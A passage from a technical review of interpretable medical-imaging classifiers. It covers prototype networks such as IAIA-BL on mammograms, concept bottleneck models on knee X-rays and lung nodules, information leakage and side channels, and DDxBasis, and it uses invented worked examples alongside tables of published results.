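Radiologists describe a breast mass partly by its edge, or margin. A spiculated margin has spikes running into the surrounding tissue and suggests cancer, while a circumscribed margin is sharp and usually indicates a benign mass. The invented example below has four patches, embeddings of two numbers, and one prototype for each margin type. The prototypes are (0.8, 0.2) for spiculated and (0.1, 0.8) for circumscribed, and the constant ε is 0.0001.

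| Patch | Embedding | Distance to spiculated | Similarity | Distance to circumscribed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 2.60 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.79 |

The highest similarities are 3.93 for the spiculated prototype and 2.60 for the circumscribed one. If each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own class and −1 for the other, the spiculated score is 3.93 − 2.60 = 1.33 and the circumscribed score is −1.33. Softmax turns these scores into a 0.93 probability that the margin is spiculated. A radiologist can see that patch 1 counted for this answer and patch 2 counted against it.

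The prototypes start as arbitrary numbers that training adjusts, so a prototype need not correspond to any real image. Projection replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch from the same class, so the software can display that patch. Almost all variants of ProtoPNet include this step, according to *This Looks Better than That*.

Projection can change predictions. If the nearest spiculated training patch has the embedding (0.8, 0.1), projection increases the prototype's distance from patch 1 to 0.05, lowers their similarity to 3.04, and reduces the probability of a spiculated margin from 0.93 to 0.71. ProtoPNet's training therefore refits the last layer's weights after projection.

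The design could also lose accuracy because it reduces everything the encoder extracts to a few similarity scores. Barnett and colleagues' final model has eleven prototypes, so it classifies the margin from eleven numbers per image.

### IAIA-BL and the radiologists' annotations

Barnett and colleagues first trained ProtoPNet unchanged on mammograms from Duke University. Its accuracy on validation images was high, but it was responding to parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis. To correct this, a radiologist marked the telling parts of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a penalty to the training:

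penalty = Σ ‖mask ⊙ similarity map‖ (prototypes of the correct margin type) + Σ ‖similarity map‖ (all other prototypes)

The mask is 0 where the radiologist marked the image and 1 everywhere else. Training therefore penalizes a prototype of the correct type for any similarity outside the marks, and a prototype of another type for any similarity at all. For images without such marks, the penalty applies to similarity outside the mass.

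The new model, IAIA-BL, also averages the highest 5% of a prototype's similarities (9 of 196 patches) instead of keeping only the highest. In the invented example, averaging the best two patches gives 2.77 for spiculated and 2.20 for circumscribed, so a single close match counts for less. The team started with five prototypes for each of three margin types (the third is "indistinct", a blurred edge), then removed four of the fifteen, which lowered AUROC by 0.004. The malignancy score is a weighted sum of the three margin scores, with weights of −16 for circumscribed, −10 for indistinct and +6 for spiculated.

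The opaque baseline was VGG-16, whose encoder IAIA-BL also uses. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| | Margin type (78 images) | Malignancy (75 images) |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 (0.848–0.974) | not reported |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) |
| Radiologists | not reported | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

Barnett and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can classify the margin as well as opaque ones or better. Their margin results are consistent with this, but the intervals are wide enough that the interpretable model could be several points worse. On malignancy, which matters more to the patient, IAIA-BL scored 0.03 lower than VGG-16, and 75 images are too few to tell whether the true loss is zero or 0.10.

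Barnett and colleagues chose the version of the VGG-16 baseline that did best on the test images, which inflated its measured performance. The same group later found a bug in the baseline's implementation, which had the opposite effect, and retrained the model for a larger study.

### IAIA-BL at other hospitals

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the original IAIA-BL and the baselines on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. They did not retrain any model on the new images.

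| AUROC | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type, Duke | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Margin type, Emory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Spiculated or not, iCAD | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Malignancy, Duke | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Malignancy, Emory | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

(The text of the study gives 0.92 for the corrected VGG-16 on Duke margins, but that figure and its interval are identical to ProtoPNet's in the results table, so it may be a slip.)

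All three models did much worse at classifying margins on images from outside Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL identified indistinct margins no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop. One radiologist labelled all the Duke training and test images, whereas several radiologists labelled the images from elsewhere, and radiologists often disagree about margins. The malignancy labels are more reliable because they come from biopsies. For malignancy, AUROC fell between Duke and Emory by 0.10 for IAIA-BL, 0.08 for VGG-16 and 0.19 for ProtoPNet, though each model's intervals for the two sites overlap.

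Moffett and colleagues also counted errors at fixed thresholds, which they set on the Duke images so that each model missed fewer than 20% of the cancers there. These counts are less favourable to IAIA-BL than the AUROCs.

| Images classified correctly | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, Duke | 30 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Benign, Duke | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
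| Malignant, Emory | 26 of 27 | 22 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Benign, Emory | 11 of 76 | 35 of 76 | 33 of 76 |

At Emory, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 found the same number of cancers, but VGG-16 cleared three times as many benign images. The true gap may be smaller, because a threshold that depends on 36 malignant images is imprecise, but IAIA-BL also raised many more false alarms at Duke. At iCAD, IAIA-BL found 398 of 447 malignant masses, compared with 312 for VGG-16. However, the iCAD set has only two benign masses, too few to measure how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

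IAIA-BL's strongest activation still fell mostly on the mass. Moffett and colleagues measured activation precision, the share of a map's strongest activation that falls inside the box drawn around the mass. It was 0.94 at Duke, 1.00 at Emory and 0.92 at iCAD. For a post hoc map of VGG-16 made with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, it was 0.70, 0.83 and 0.43, respectively. They conclude that the background did not cause IAIA-BL's failure, and that restricting a model to the relevant part of the image is not enough to make it work at a new hospital.

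The first conclusion needs some caution because the boxes at Emory appeared looser, which raises the score. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, that an encoder's wide receptive field can let tissue outside a displayed patch affect the patch's score.

### Two prototype networks that failed on chest X-rays

Prototype models performed very differently from MedicalPatchNet, which nearly matched a whole-film model on the CheXpert films. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and a later design, PIP-Net, on the same films, using the developers' public code and default settings.

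ProtoPNet's mean AUROC over the fourteen labels was 0.502, and no label exceeded 0.525. For thirteen labels, the selection procedure gave a threshold of zero, so the model flagged every film.

PIP-Net treats each of the encoder's 768 output channels as a prototype. It first learns these prototypes without labels, by rewarding channels that respond alike to two altered copies of the same image. It then learns non-negative weights, so a match can only count in favour of a label. On CheXpert it scored 0.837 for "no finding" and 0.613 for support devices. For the other twelve labels, Wienholt and colleagues report zero on every measure. These zeros are probably not real measurements, since a model that gave every film the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5, but PIP-Net was evidently useless for those labels.

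Wienholt and colleagues offer several explanations, which they call hypotheses:

- Both training procedures assume one label per image. ProtoPNet pulls patches towards prototypes of the image's own class and pushes them away from all others. A film that shows both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung then makes contradictory demands.
- Keeping only the best match suits a small, distinctive sign. An enlarged heart or a diffuse haze has no single telling patch, and the best match may be a rib or a piece of text.
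- Rare labels provide few patches to learn from, so their prototypes may settle on background.
- PIP-Net repeatedly shrinks small weights to zero during training. A label that loses its links to the prototypes early on may never regain them.

The default settings were not a fair test of the prototype design, because they came from problems in which every image has one label. The scores suggest that training failed. ProtoPNet scored only 0.489 on support devices, while the whole-film model and every version of MedicalPatchNet scored at least 0.966. A network that cannot detect a pacemaker has learned almost nothing, so its score does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. The experiment does show that developers cannot expect this code to work without changes on films with several findings. Wienholt and colleagues put the results in their supplement and do not treat the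 two networks as serious competitors.

Other prototype networks allow for several findings. Le and colleagues describe XProtoNet, which learns how large an area each prototype should cover, and CIPL, which compares images to separate diseases that occur together. Their developers tested both networks on NIH chest X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues could not include XProtoNet because its code was not public. A fairer test would use one of these networks and first confirm that it can fit its training images.

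### The published record

Le and colleagues searched the literature up to November 7, 2026 and found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. They analysed 101 of them in depth. Only 26 of these 101 display a matching image region or a whole past case as an explanation, and most use prototypes for other purposes, such as learning from few labels. Four of the 26 tested whether the explanation was faithful, two tested it with people, and four reported results on data from a source that supplied no training images.

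The survey reports that several prototype models match the accuracy of opaque ones on their own benchmarks, but with more complex designs and training. For one of its two examples, a mammography model, the developers trained an ordinary opaque classifier, transferred what it had learned to a prototype network and then combined the predictions of both. Part of the final score therefore bypasses the prototypes, and the accuracy is that of a hybrid. Le and colleagues recommend switching off the prototype branch in such models to see how much the prediction changes.

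The survey's selection rules also make it less likely to include prototype networks that lost accuracy, because such results are less likely to reach leading journals. For classification and for segmentation (outlining organs or lesions), its core group excludes preprints, workshop papers, lower-ranked journals and studies that only apply an existing design to new data. Only 49 of 434 studies in these two areas qualified. These rules suit the survey's purpose, which was to map the range of designs, and Le and colleagues warn that their counts are not evidence that any design improves accuracy. A keyword search would miss the failures on CheXpert, which appear in the supplement to a paper about another method whose title and abstract do not mention prototypes.

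An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 teams each test a prototype network whose true AUROC is 0.02 lower than that of its opaque counterpart, using test sets so small that the measured difference has a standard error of 0.03. If journals accept a paper only when the prototype network scores higher or falls short by less than 0.01, they will publish about 37 papers, which will report an average gain of about 0.01.

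Weak baselines have the same effect. Le and colleagues note that a new prototype model usually also differs from the models it is compared with in encoder, pretraining and data, and they recommend comparing each model with the same encoder without its prototype layer. The IAIA-BL study largely followed this recommendation. IAIA-BL tied on margins at Duke and scored lower than VGG-16 on malignancy at both sites. However, VGG-16 was already an old design in 2021, so this comparison does not show how IAIA-BL would perform against the best opaque model a hospital could obtain.

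### Whether a match in the embedding looks like a match to a clinician

A more basic objection is that the network measures resemblance as distance between embeddings, which training shapes to separate diagnoses, not to reproduce a radiologist's sense of likeness. Two patches may be close because both contain a text marker or share a scanner's contrast. The radiologist sees the two patches side by side and has to guess what they have in common. Le and colleagues say that mathematical closeness is assumed to reflect biological similarity, and note that prototypes can capture text markers, image edges or coloured patches stuck to the skin.

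One response is to guide the prototypes with expert marks, as IAIA-BL does. This placed them more accurately, but not exactly. In the original study, 94% of the strongest activation fell on the mass, but only 41% fell on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, compared with 24% for ProtoPNet. Marks also control only where a prototype responds, so a prototype in the right place may still respond to brightness instead of spikes.

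Another reply is that people can inspect the prototypes and delete the bad ones, which is impossible with an ordinary embedding. The survey describes how PIP-Net's developers disabled prototypes that had picked up shortcuts in skin and bone images. Someone has to recognise the shortcut first, which is easier for a coloured patch than for a subtle difference in texture. Deletion can also reduce accuracy, which fell sharply when Donnelly and colleagues removed one suspect prototype from their skin-lesion classifier.

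Developers can also restrict the encoder. Djoumessi and colleagues built a prototype network on BagNet, so that a displayed patch contains nearly everything that affected its score. The clinician still cannot tell which property of the patch caused the match. Accuracy may also fall for diseases with large lesions, as it did for BagNet without prototypes.

Le and colleagues propose testing for shortcuts by adding a known false cue, such as a marker, to the training images, counting how often the prototypes respond to it, and measuring accuracy after removing it. The test would show whether the model relies on that cue, but not whether clinicians understand the remaining matches.

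Naming each prototype addresses the objection most directly. Huy and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, tie every prototype to a clinical finding, such as lung opacity, before the model predicts a disease. The radiologist can then check whether the named finding is present instead of guessing what two patches have in common. However, developers need labels for the findings and have to make sure that each score measures the finding it is named after.

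## Matched comparisons of models that predict through named clinical findings

A concept bottleneck model first scores named clinical findings in the image, such as a visible pleural line, and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist can check each score against the image and overwrite any that are wrong.

The idea is older than modern deep networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple way to build it into one: shrink one layer until it has a single number for each finding, and train each number to match experts' labels for that finding. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

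- Independent training teaches the first part to score findings from images and the second part to diagnose from the experts' labels. The second part meets the model's own imperfect scores only in use.
- Sequential training finishes the first part and then trains the second part on its scores, so the second part can adjust to typical errors.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the findings. If λ is small, the scores can drift away from the findings they are named after whenever that helps the diagnosis.

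The second part is often a weighted sum, but it can also be a decision tree, as in a chest X-ray model described in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026).

Developers also choose what the second part receives. A soft bottleneck passes on probabilities such as 0.55 or 0.98, while a hard one passes on only "present" or "absent". Hard scores are easier to read but discard the model's uncertainty. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared the two on three collections of photographs and found the hard version 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate.

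### A correction that changes the diagnosis

The invented bottleneck model below estimates the probability of a pneumothorax from three findings. The radiologist sees that the supposed pleural line is a skin fold, which can look like the edge of a lung, and sets the pleural line score to 0.

| Finding | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pleural line | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
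| No lung markings beyond the line | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unusually deep angle between ribs and diaphragm | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Logit | | | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Probability | | | 0.77 | 0.08 |

A saliency map would not have allowed this correction, even if it had marked the same spot.

### When the list of findings is complete

A bottleneck need not lose any accuracy if its list of findings is complete. In the notation of information theory, the list is complete when

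I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here X is the image, C the true findings and Y the diagnosis. The formula means that someone who already knows the findings learns nothing more about the diagnosis from the image. The model must also score the findings accurately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of findings are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name every relevant finding in advance.

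Suppose a model for lung nodules scores spiculation but not calcium deposits, which often suggest that a nodule is benign. Here are 100 invented nodules, all spiculated.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| No calcium | 48 | 12 |
| Calcium | 4 | 36 |

A model that scores both findings can classify the first row as malignant and the second as benign, which gives 16 errors. Without a calcium score, the second part of the model receives the same input for all 100 nodules. It then makes the fewest errors, 48, by classifying them all as malignant. Neither more training images nor a correction would help, because the spiculation score is already right, but an opaque network could still use the calcium.

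### Knee X-rays in 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. All the models used the same encoder, ResNet-18. The table shows the root mean square error, the typical gap between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade, with two standard deviations over repeated training runs.

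| Model | Error in grade |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Opaque | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Opaque, also trained to predict the findings | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

The bottleneck outperformed the ordinary opaque model, but it also learned from the labels for the findings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. The last model had the same labels but could also use the rest of the image, and its error is within 0.007 of the best bottleneck's. The extra labels therefore seem to explain most of the bottleneck's lead, though the bottleneck did not lose any accuracy.

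Knee grading suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these ten findings to assign the grade, which makes the list close to complete by definition. Koh and colleagues also tested the models on 200 species of birds, where the listed features do not define the species. The joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the sequential one 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for the opaque model.

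On the knee data, replacing the model's scores for two findings with the recorded values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Those values came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment shows the benefit of correct values but not how accurately clinicians would supply them. Of the three training methods, the independent bottleneck was the least accurate without corrections but the most accurate when all ten findings were corrected, because its second part had learned from true findings. A joint bottleneck with λ set to 0.01 became slightly less accurate after corrections because its scores did not match the findings well.

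Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose judging bottleneck models by their accuracy after a clinician makes a limited number of corrections, minus the accuracy of an opaque model. This measure gives bottleneck models credit for allowing such corrections, which opaque models cannot. But it also counts the clinician's knowledge as part of the model's performance, so a hospital would still need to know the model's accuracy without corrections and how long the corrections take.

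### Lung nodules and skin lesions in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the knee experiment is a study of lung nodules on CT scans. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, trained three encoders, each with and without a bottleneck of six findings, including spiculation, margin and texture. They used 764 nodules from 348 patients and repeated the training with three random seeds. One encoder, Mamba, processes image patches in order and keeps a running summary. The table gives AUROCs.

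| Encoder | Opaque | Bottleneck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.9079 | 0.8454 | 0.0625 |
| Vision transformer | 0.8760 | 0.8725 | 0.0035 |
| Mamba | 0.8692 | 0.8428 | 0.0264 |

The convolutional network's loss was statistically significant with all three seeds, but the vision transformer's was not significant with any. The vision transformer's small loss is less impressive because its opaque version was well behind the best opaque model. The best bottleneck model scores 0.035 below the best opaque model and ranks about 13% of patient pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 9% for the opaque model.

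Parveen and Zia also replaced the scores that one Mamba bottleneck model predicted for the findings with the radiologists' own ratings. The model's AUROC rose from about 0.84 to 0.893 with five ratings and 0.890 with all six, still below that of the opaque convolutional network. The six findings probably omit something that the image shows. Parveen and Zia left out calcification and internal structure because radiologists had rated them in categories instead of on a scale. The gap may also remain because the second part of the model had learned from predicted scores and did not make the best use of true ratings.

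The corrections did not always help. The AUROC rose steadily in only 7 of 15 training runs. In one example, using all six ratings lowered the AUROC for one of the five test groups from 0.876 to 0.856. Parveen and Zia did not find the cause.

The labels probably favoured the bottleneck model, because the findings and the "diagnosis" came from the same radiologists. A nodule counted as malignant if they rated it, on average, as likely to be malignant. Parveen and Zia also excluded nodules with ratings near the middle of the scale. The loss of accuracy could be different for doubtful nodules, or if biopsy results were used as the labels.

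The published numbers for skin lesions are less informative. In *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) state that concept models lose performance and propose one meant to avoid the loss. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared their model, UniCon, with twelve others, mostly concept models. None was an opaque version of UniCon with the same encoder and training, so how its bottleneck affects accuracy is unknown.

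| AUROC for diagnosis | Original bottleneck design | UniCon |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (magnified images) | 0.885 | 0.903 |
| SkinCon (ordinary photographs) | 0.880 | 0.950 |
| PH2 (external validation) | 0.728 | 0.786 |

Both models scored more than 0.1 lower on PH2, which also contains magnified images, than on Derm7pt. The test sets were small, with 101 images from Derm7pt and 120 from PH2. Correct findings raised UniCon's accuracy by up to 7.1%, and deliberately wrong ones lowered it. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that corrections do not consistently improve performance on medical images that differ from the training data, so they may be less useful at a new hospital, where they are needed most.

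All these models need labels for every finding. Skirzyński and colleagues note that ten findings take ten times as much work to annotate as one. Of the 123 concept-bottleneck papers they examined, 72 used the same bird photographs. Five of the ten most popular datasets were medical, and each had problems with its labels, such as subjective findings in the skin collections and, in CheXpert, findings that radiologists' reports never mentioned. Wu and colleagues kept only 18 of SkinCon's 48 findings because the others lacked labels for more than 99% of the images. Labeling findings can partly offset this work by reducing the number of images needed for training. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the films was about as accurate as the opaque model trained on all of them. Some newer models use pretrained encoders to generate the findings automatically, which avoids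 the annotation but makes it less certain what each score means.

### Leakage

A soft score can contain information beyond the finding it is named after. For example, a model might give "visible pleural line" a score of 0.90 when it detects the line alone and 0.99 when the X-ray also shows a chest drain. To a radiologist, both scores mean that the line is present. But the second part of the model can learn that scores above 0.95 nearly always occur with a pneumothorax. The diagnosis then depends partly on the drain, although the display lists only the pleural line.

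This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it as a score that contains more information about the diagnosis, or about another finding, than the true finding does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Ĉᵢ is the model's score for finding i, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the true findings. Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the scores to improve the diagnosis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) was among the first papers to report the problem. A model can match an opaque one's accuracy through leakage, but it is then no longer transparent, so equal accuracy does not show whether transparency reduces accuracy.

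To test whether models predict through the findings, Park assigned each training image the findings of another image chosen at random and retrained the models. The shuffled findings are unrelated to the image or its class, so a model that predicts through them should do no better than guessing. On a collection of photographs with 100 classes, the hard bottleneck scored 1%, the same as guessing. LF-CBM, which uses continuous scores and automatically generated findings, scored 65.3% with shuffled findings and about 65% with the real ones.

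Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. In LF-CBM, the scores are a weighted sum of the embedding, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one:

prediction = W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h

A model that predicts through a long enough list of named findings can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the image embedding, whatever the findings are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the findings with random strings of letters, linear bottlenecks still classified over 85% of images correctly. Adding a nonlinear layer before the scores made accuracy depend on the choice of findings.

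*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another test, which doesn't require retraining the bottleneck. Researchers take the findings least related to the diagnosis and train two simple classifiers to predict the diagnosis, one from the true labels for those findings and one from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the diagnosis better than the true labels do, they must contain information beyond the findings themselves.

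Few medical comparisons test for leakage. Parveen and Zia tested whether the features behind one finding predicted the other findings better than the true findings predict one another. In their final Mamba model, the features' AUROC was higher by 0.005, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They ran this test only on versions of Mamba, so the vision transformer's bottleneck may have lost so little performance because it leaked.

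### Whether leakage is always a fault

The most detailed audit of leakage used photographs of birds. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers on the features that people had marked in each photograph, without the images themselves. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. They then trained concept models on the same labels together with the photographs. An ordinary joint bottleneck reached 58.2%, and CEM, a variant that stores a list of numbers for each feature as well as the score it displays, reached 67.5%.

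Saralajew and colleagues then tried to predict the species from the displayed scores alone. For CEM, accuracy fell by 15 points, so much of its performance came from numbers a user never sees. For the ordinary bottleneck, it fell by only one point, to 57.2%, which means the extra information was in the scores themselves. With those scores rounded to yes or no, accuracy was still 52.1%. Yes-or-no scores therefore do not guarantee that a model detects each feature from the right evidence, even if they pass the shuffling test.

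Saralajew and colleagues replaced the encoder with versions of BagNet, which sees only small patches, to find where the leaked information entered. These models used one list of features for each species. Accuracy from the displayed scores fell from 72% with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 43% with 33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. A network that sees the whole bird can recognise the species and infer the colour of a wing it has not examined. But small patches also made the feature scores less accurate, so leakage does not explain the whole drop. The labels are also noisy, and a photograph may contain real evidence about a feature that a yes-or-no label misses. They therefore treat 37% as a reference point rather than an upper limit.

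Medical findings may be harder to infer from a disease grade than a bird's features are from its species. Many bird models learn from labels that are identical for every photograph of a species, so a model that identifies the species can predict every feature label. In the knee data, radiologists labelled each film separately, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings. A network could still guess a bone spur from general signs of severe arthritis.

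If the list of findings is incomplete, a model that uses only those findings must lose accuracy, and the findings cannot fully explain the diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when findings are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to diagnose well when every finding has been corrected, which encourages it to keep the missing information without ignoring the named findings.

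*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a reply that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines two conditions proposed for benign leakage. The first is that the model must retain the information that the named findings lack, and the second is that information about each finding must stay in that finding's own score. The paper proves that correcting the scores can make predictions arbitrarily worse even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. This happens because the model has learned to interpret its hidden information together with its own mistaken scores, and a correction breaks up that combination.

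Clinicians would also rarely correct every finding, and partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. In the invented pneumothorax model, suppose a patient has the disease and the scores are 0.3 for the pleural line, 0.4 for missing lung markings and 0.9 for a deep angle. The first two should be 1 and the third 0, but the errors largely cancel out and the model gives a probability of 0.67. If the radiologist corrects only the deep angle, the probability falls to 0.25 and the model misses the disease. If the radiologist corrects all three, the probability is 0.97.

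Verghese and colleagues found that training for fully corrected findings did not reliably prevent harmful corrections, which were more common when the list of findings was incomplete. They added a penalty for any correction that increases the error along the way. Using both methods made harmful corrections rarer and smaller while preserving accuracy.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general problem of deep networks. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when findings are missing, but want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the findings. Identifying the source is the more important point for a hospital. Benign leakage may make a model more accurate and easier to correct, but the radiologist still cannot see all the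 reasons for the diagnosis. If one of the hidden reasons is a chest drain, the model may also fail elsewhere.

### Side channels

Developers can also let extra information through openly by adding a side channel, a second route from the image to the diagnosis that bypasses the findings. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a pathology model, has one because named findings may cover only part of the relevant evidence in the tissue. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can read. They instead train the bottleneck to imitate an opaque model's outputs, without adding a side channel.

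Keeping the side channel separate lets researchers switch it off. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same without the side channel. For example, if a model has an AUROC of 0.90 with its side channel, 0.86 without it, and an independence score of 0.92, the side channel adds 0.04 to the AUROC and changes the diagnosis for 8 patients in 100. With 1,000 test cases, the measured score has at least a 98% chance of being within 5 percentage points of the true one. But the score counts only changed diagnoses, so a side channel that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.95 does not affect it.

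Ideally, a model would use the side channel only where the findings are insufficient. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that came close to this on pictures of clothing. Its side channel was nearly constant for trousers, which the listed features fully identify, but varied for shirts and T-shirts, which cannot be distinguished by those features.

Side channels also interfere with corrections. Koh and colleagues warned that the hidden route may carry its own version of a finding, which stays the same when a clinician changes the visible score. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by learning how the hidden values vary with the findings. In a simple case with one finding and one hidden value r, the update is

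new r = old r + (covariance of r and the finding ÷ variance of the finding) × change in the finding

If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, lowering the finding's logit by 2 lowers the hidden value by 1.2. Marcou and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than competing models on several datasets with incomplete findings, and that corrections remained effective.

Adding a side channel makes a bottleneck less transparent and does not always increase accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested one bottleneck, PCBM, with and without a side channel. The version with the side channel had a lower AUROC on Derm7pt (0.875 against 0.890), SkinCon (0.885 against 0.895) and PH2 (0.715 against 0.742), though the differences on Derm7pt and SkinCon are within the reported variation.

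## Transparent classifiers built on large pretrained models

Training a concept bottleneck requires labels for every finding, and training an encoder requires more images than most hospitals have. Developers can avoid both requirements by using a frozen pretrained encoder, as in the later pooling experiments. They run each scan through the encoder once, store the embeddings, and train only a small classifier on them, using their own labelled cases.

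A linear probe makes only the last step readable. It shows how much each number in the embedding added to the logit, but not what the number stands for. More transparent designs therefore put something recognisable between the embedding and the diagnosis, such as an image region or a named tissue feature, although the encoder stays opaque.

### How DDxBasis reaches a diagnosis

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) presents a classifier modelled on differential diagnosis, in which a doctor weighs the findings that separate one candidate disease from another. The classifier's encoder is DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on everyday images. Each of its twelve layers produces an embedding for every patch of the image.

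In each layer, twelve units called slots compete for the patches and so divide the image into regions, such as a skin lesion, its border and the skin around it. The model records the average embedding of each region and how the numbers vary together within it, which preserves texture. From this record it computes a gate g between 0 and 1 for whether the region shows the pattern that the slot has learned. Huang and colleagues call the 144 patterns concepts, though nobody labels or names them in advance. Each concept u adds its gate times a non-negative weight to the logit of each diagnosis k:

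logit_k = b_k + Σ g_u W_uk

A list of 144 contributions is too long to read, so a further step sorts the concepts into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses. A concept may belong to several poles, but its shares must add up to 1. If a concept adds 2 to the melanoma logit and belongs 75% to one axis and 25% to another, the axes receive 1.5 and 0.5. The sorted model therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the unsorted one.

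This invented example compares melanoma with a harmless mole.

| Axis | Evidence for melanoma | Evidence for mole | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven or even pigment | 3.1 | 1.2 | +1.9 |
| Smooth or scaly surface | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Lighting and camera | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Constants | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4.6 | 3.1 | +1.5 |

The model predicts melanoma mainly because of the pigment, but a dermatologist can see that the camera also contributed. The software adds a map of each axis and typical images for its two ends. It can also redraw the patient's image, shifting one axis towards the other diagnosis until the prediction changes.

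The maps are less exact than the sums because, as in the BagNet with attention layers, a region's score can also depend on other parts of the image.

### DDxBasis on five medical tasks

Huang and colleagues retrained the competing models on the same data splits. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, except for chest X-rays, where it gives AUROC times 100. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The attentive probe is a linear probe with learned attention pooling. The last row gives the range of the best published results from specialised models.

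| Model | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Unstained white cells | Bone marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 71.1 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| Attentive probe | 76.4 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| PNP (prototypes) | 73.8 | 97.9 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| PIP-Net (prototypes) | 69.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| ProtoViT (prototypes, encoder retrained) | 76.6 | 99.3 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
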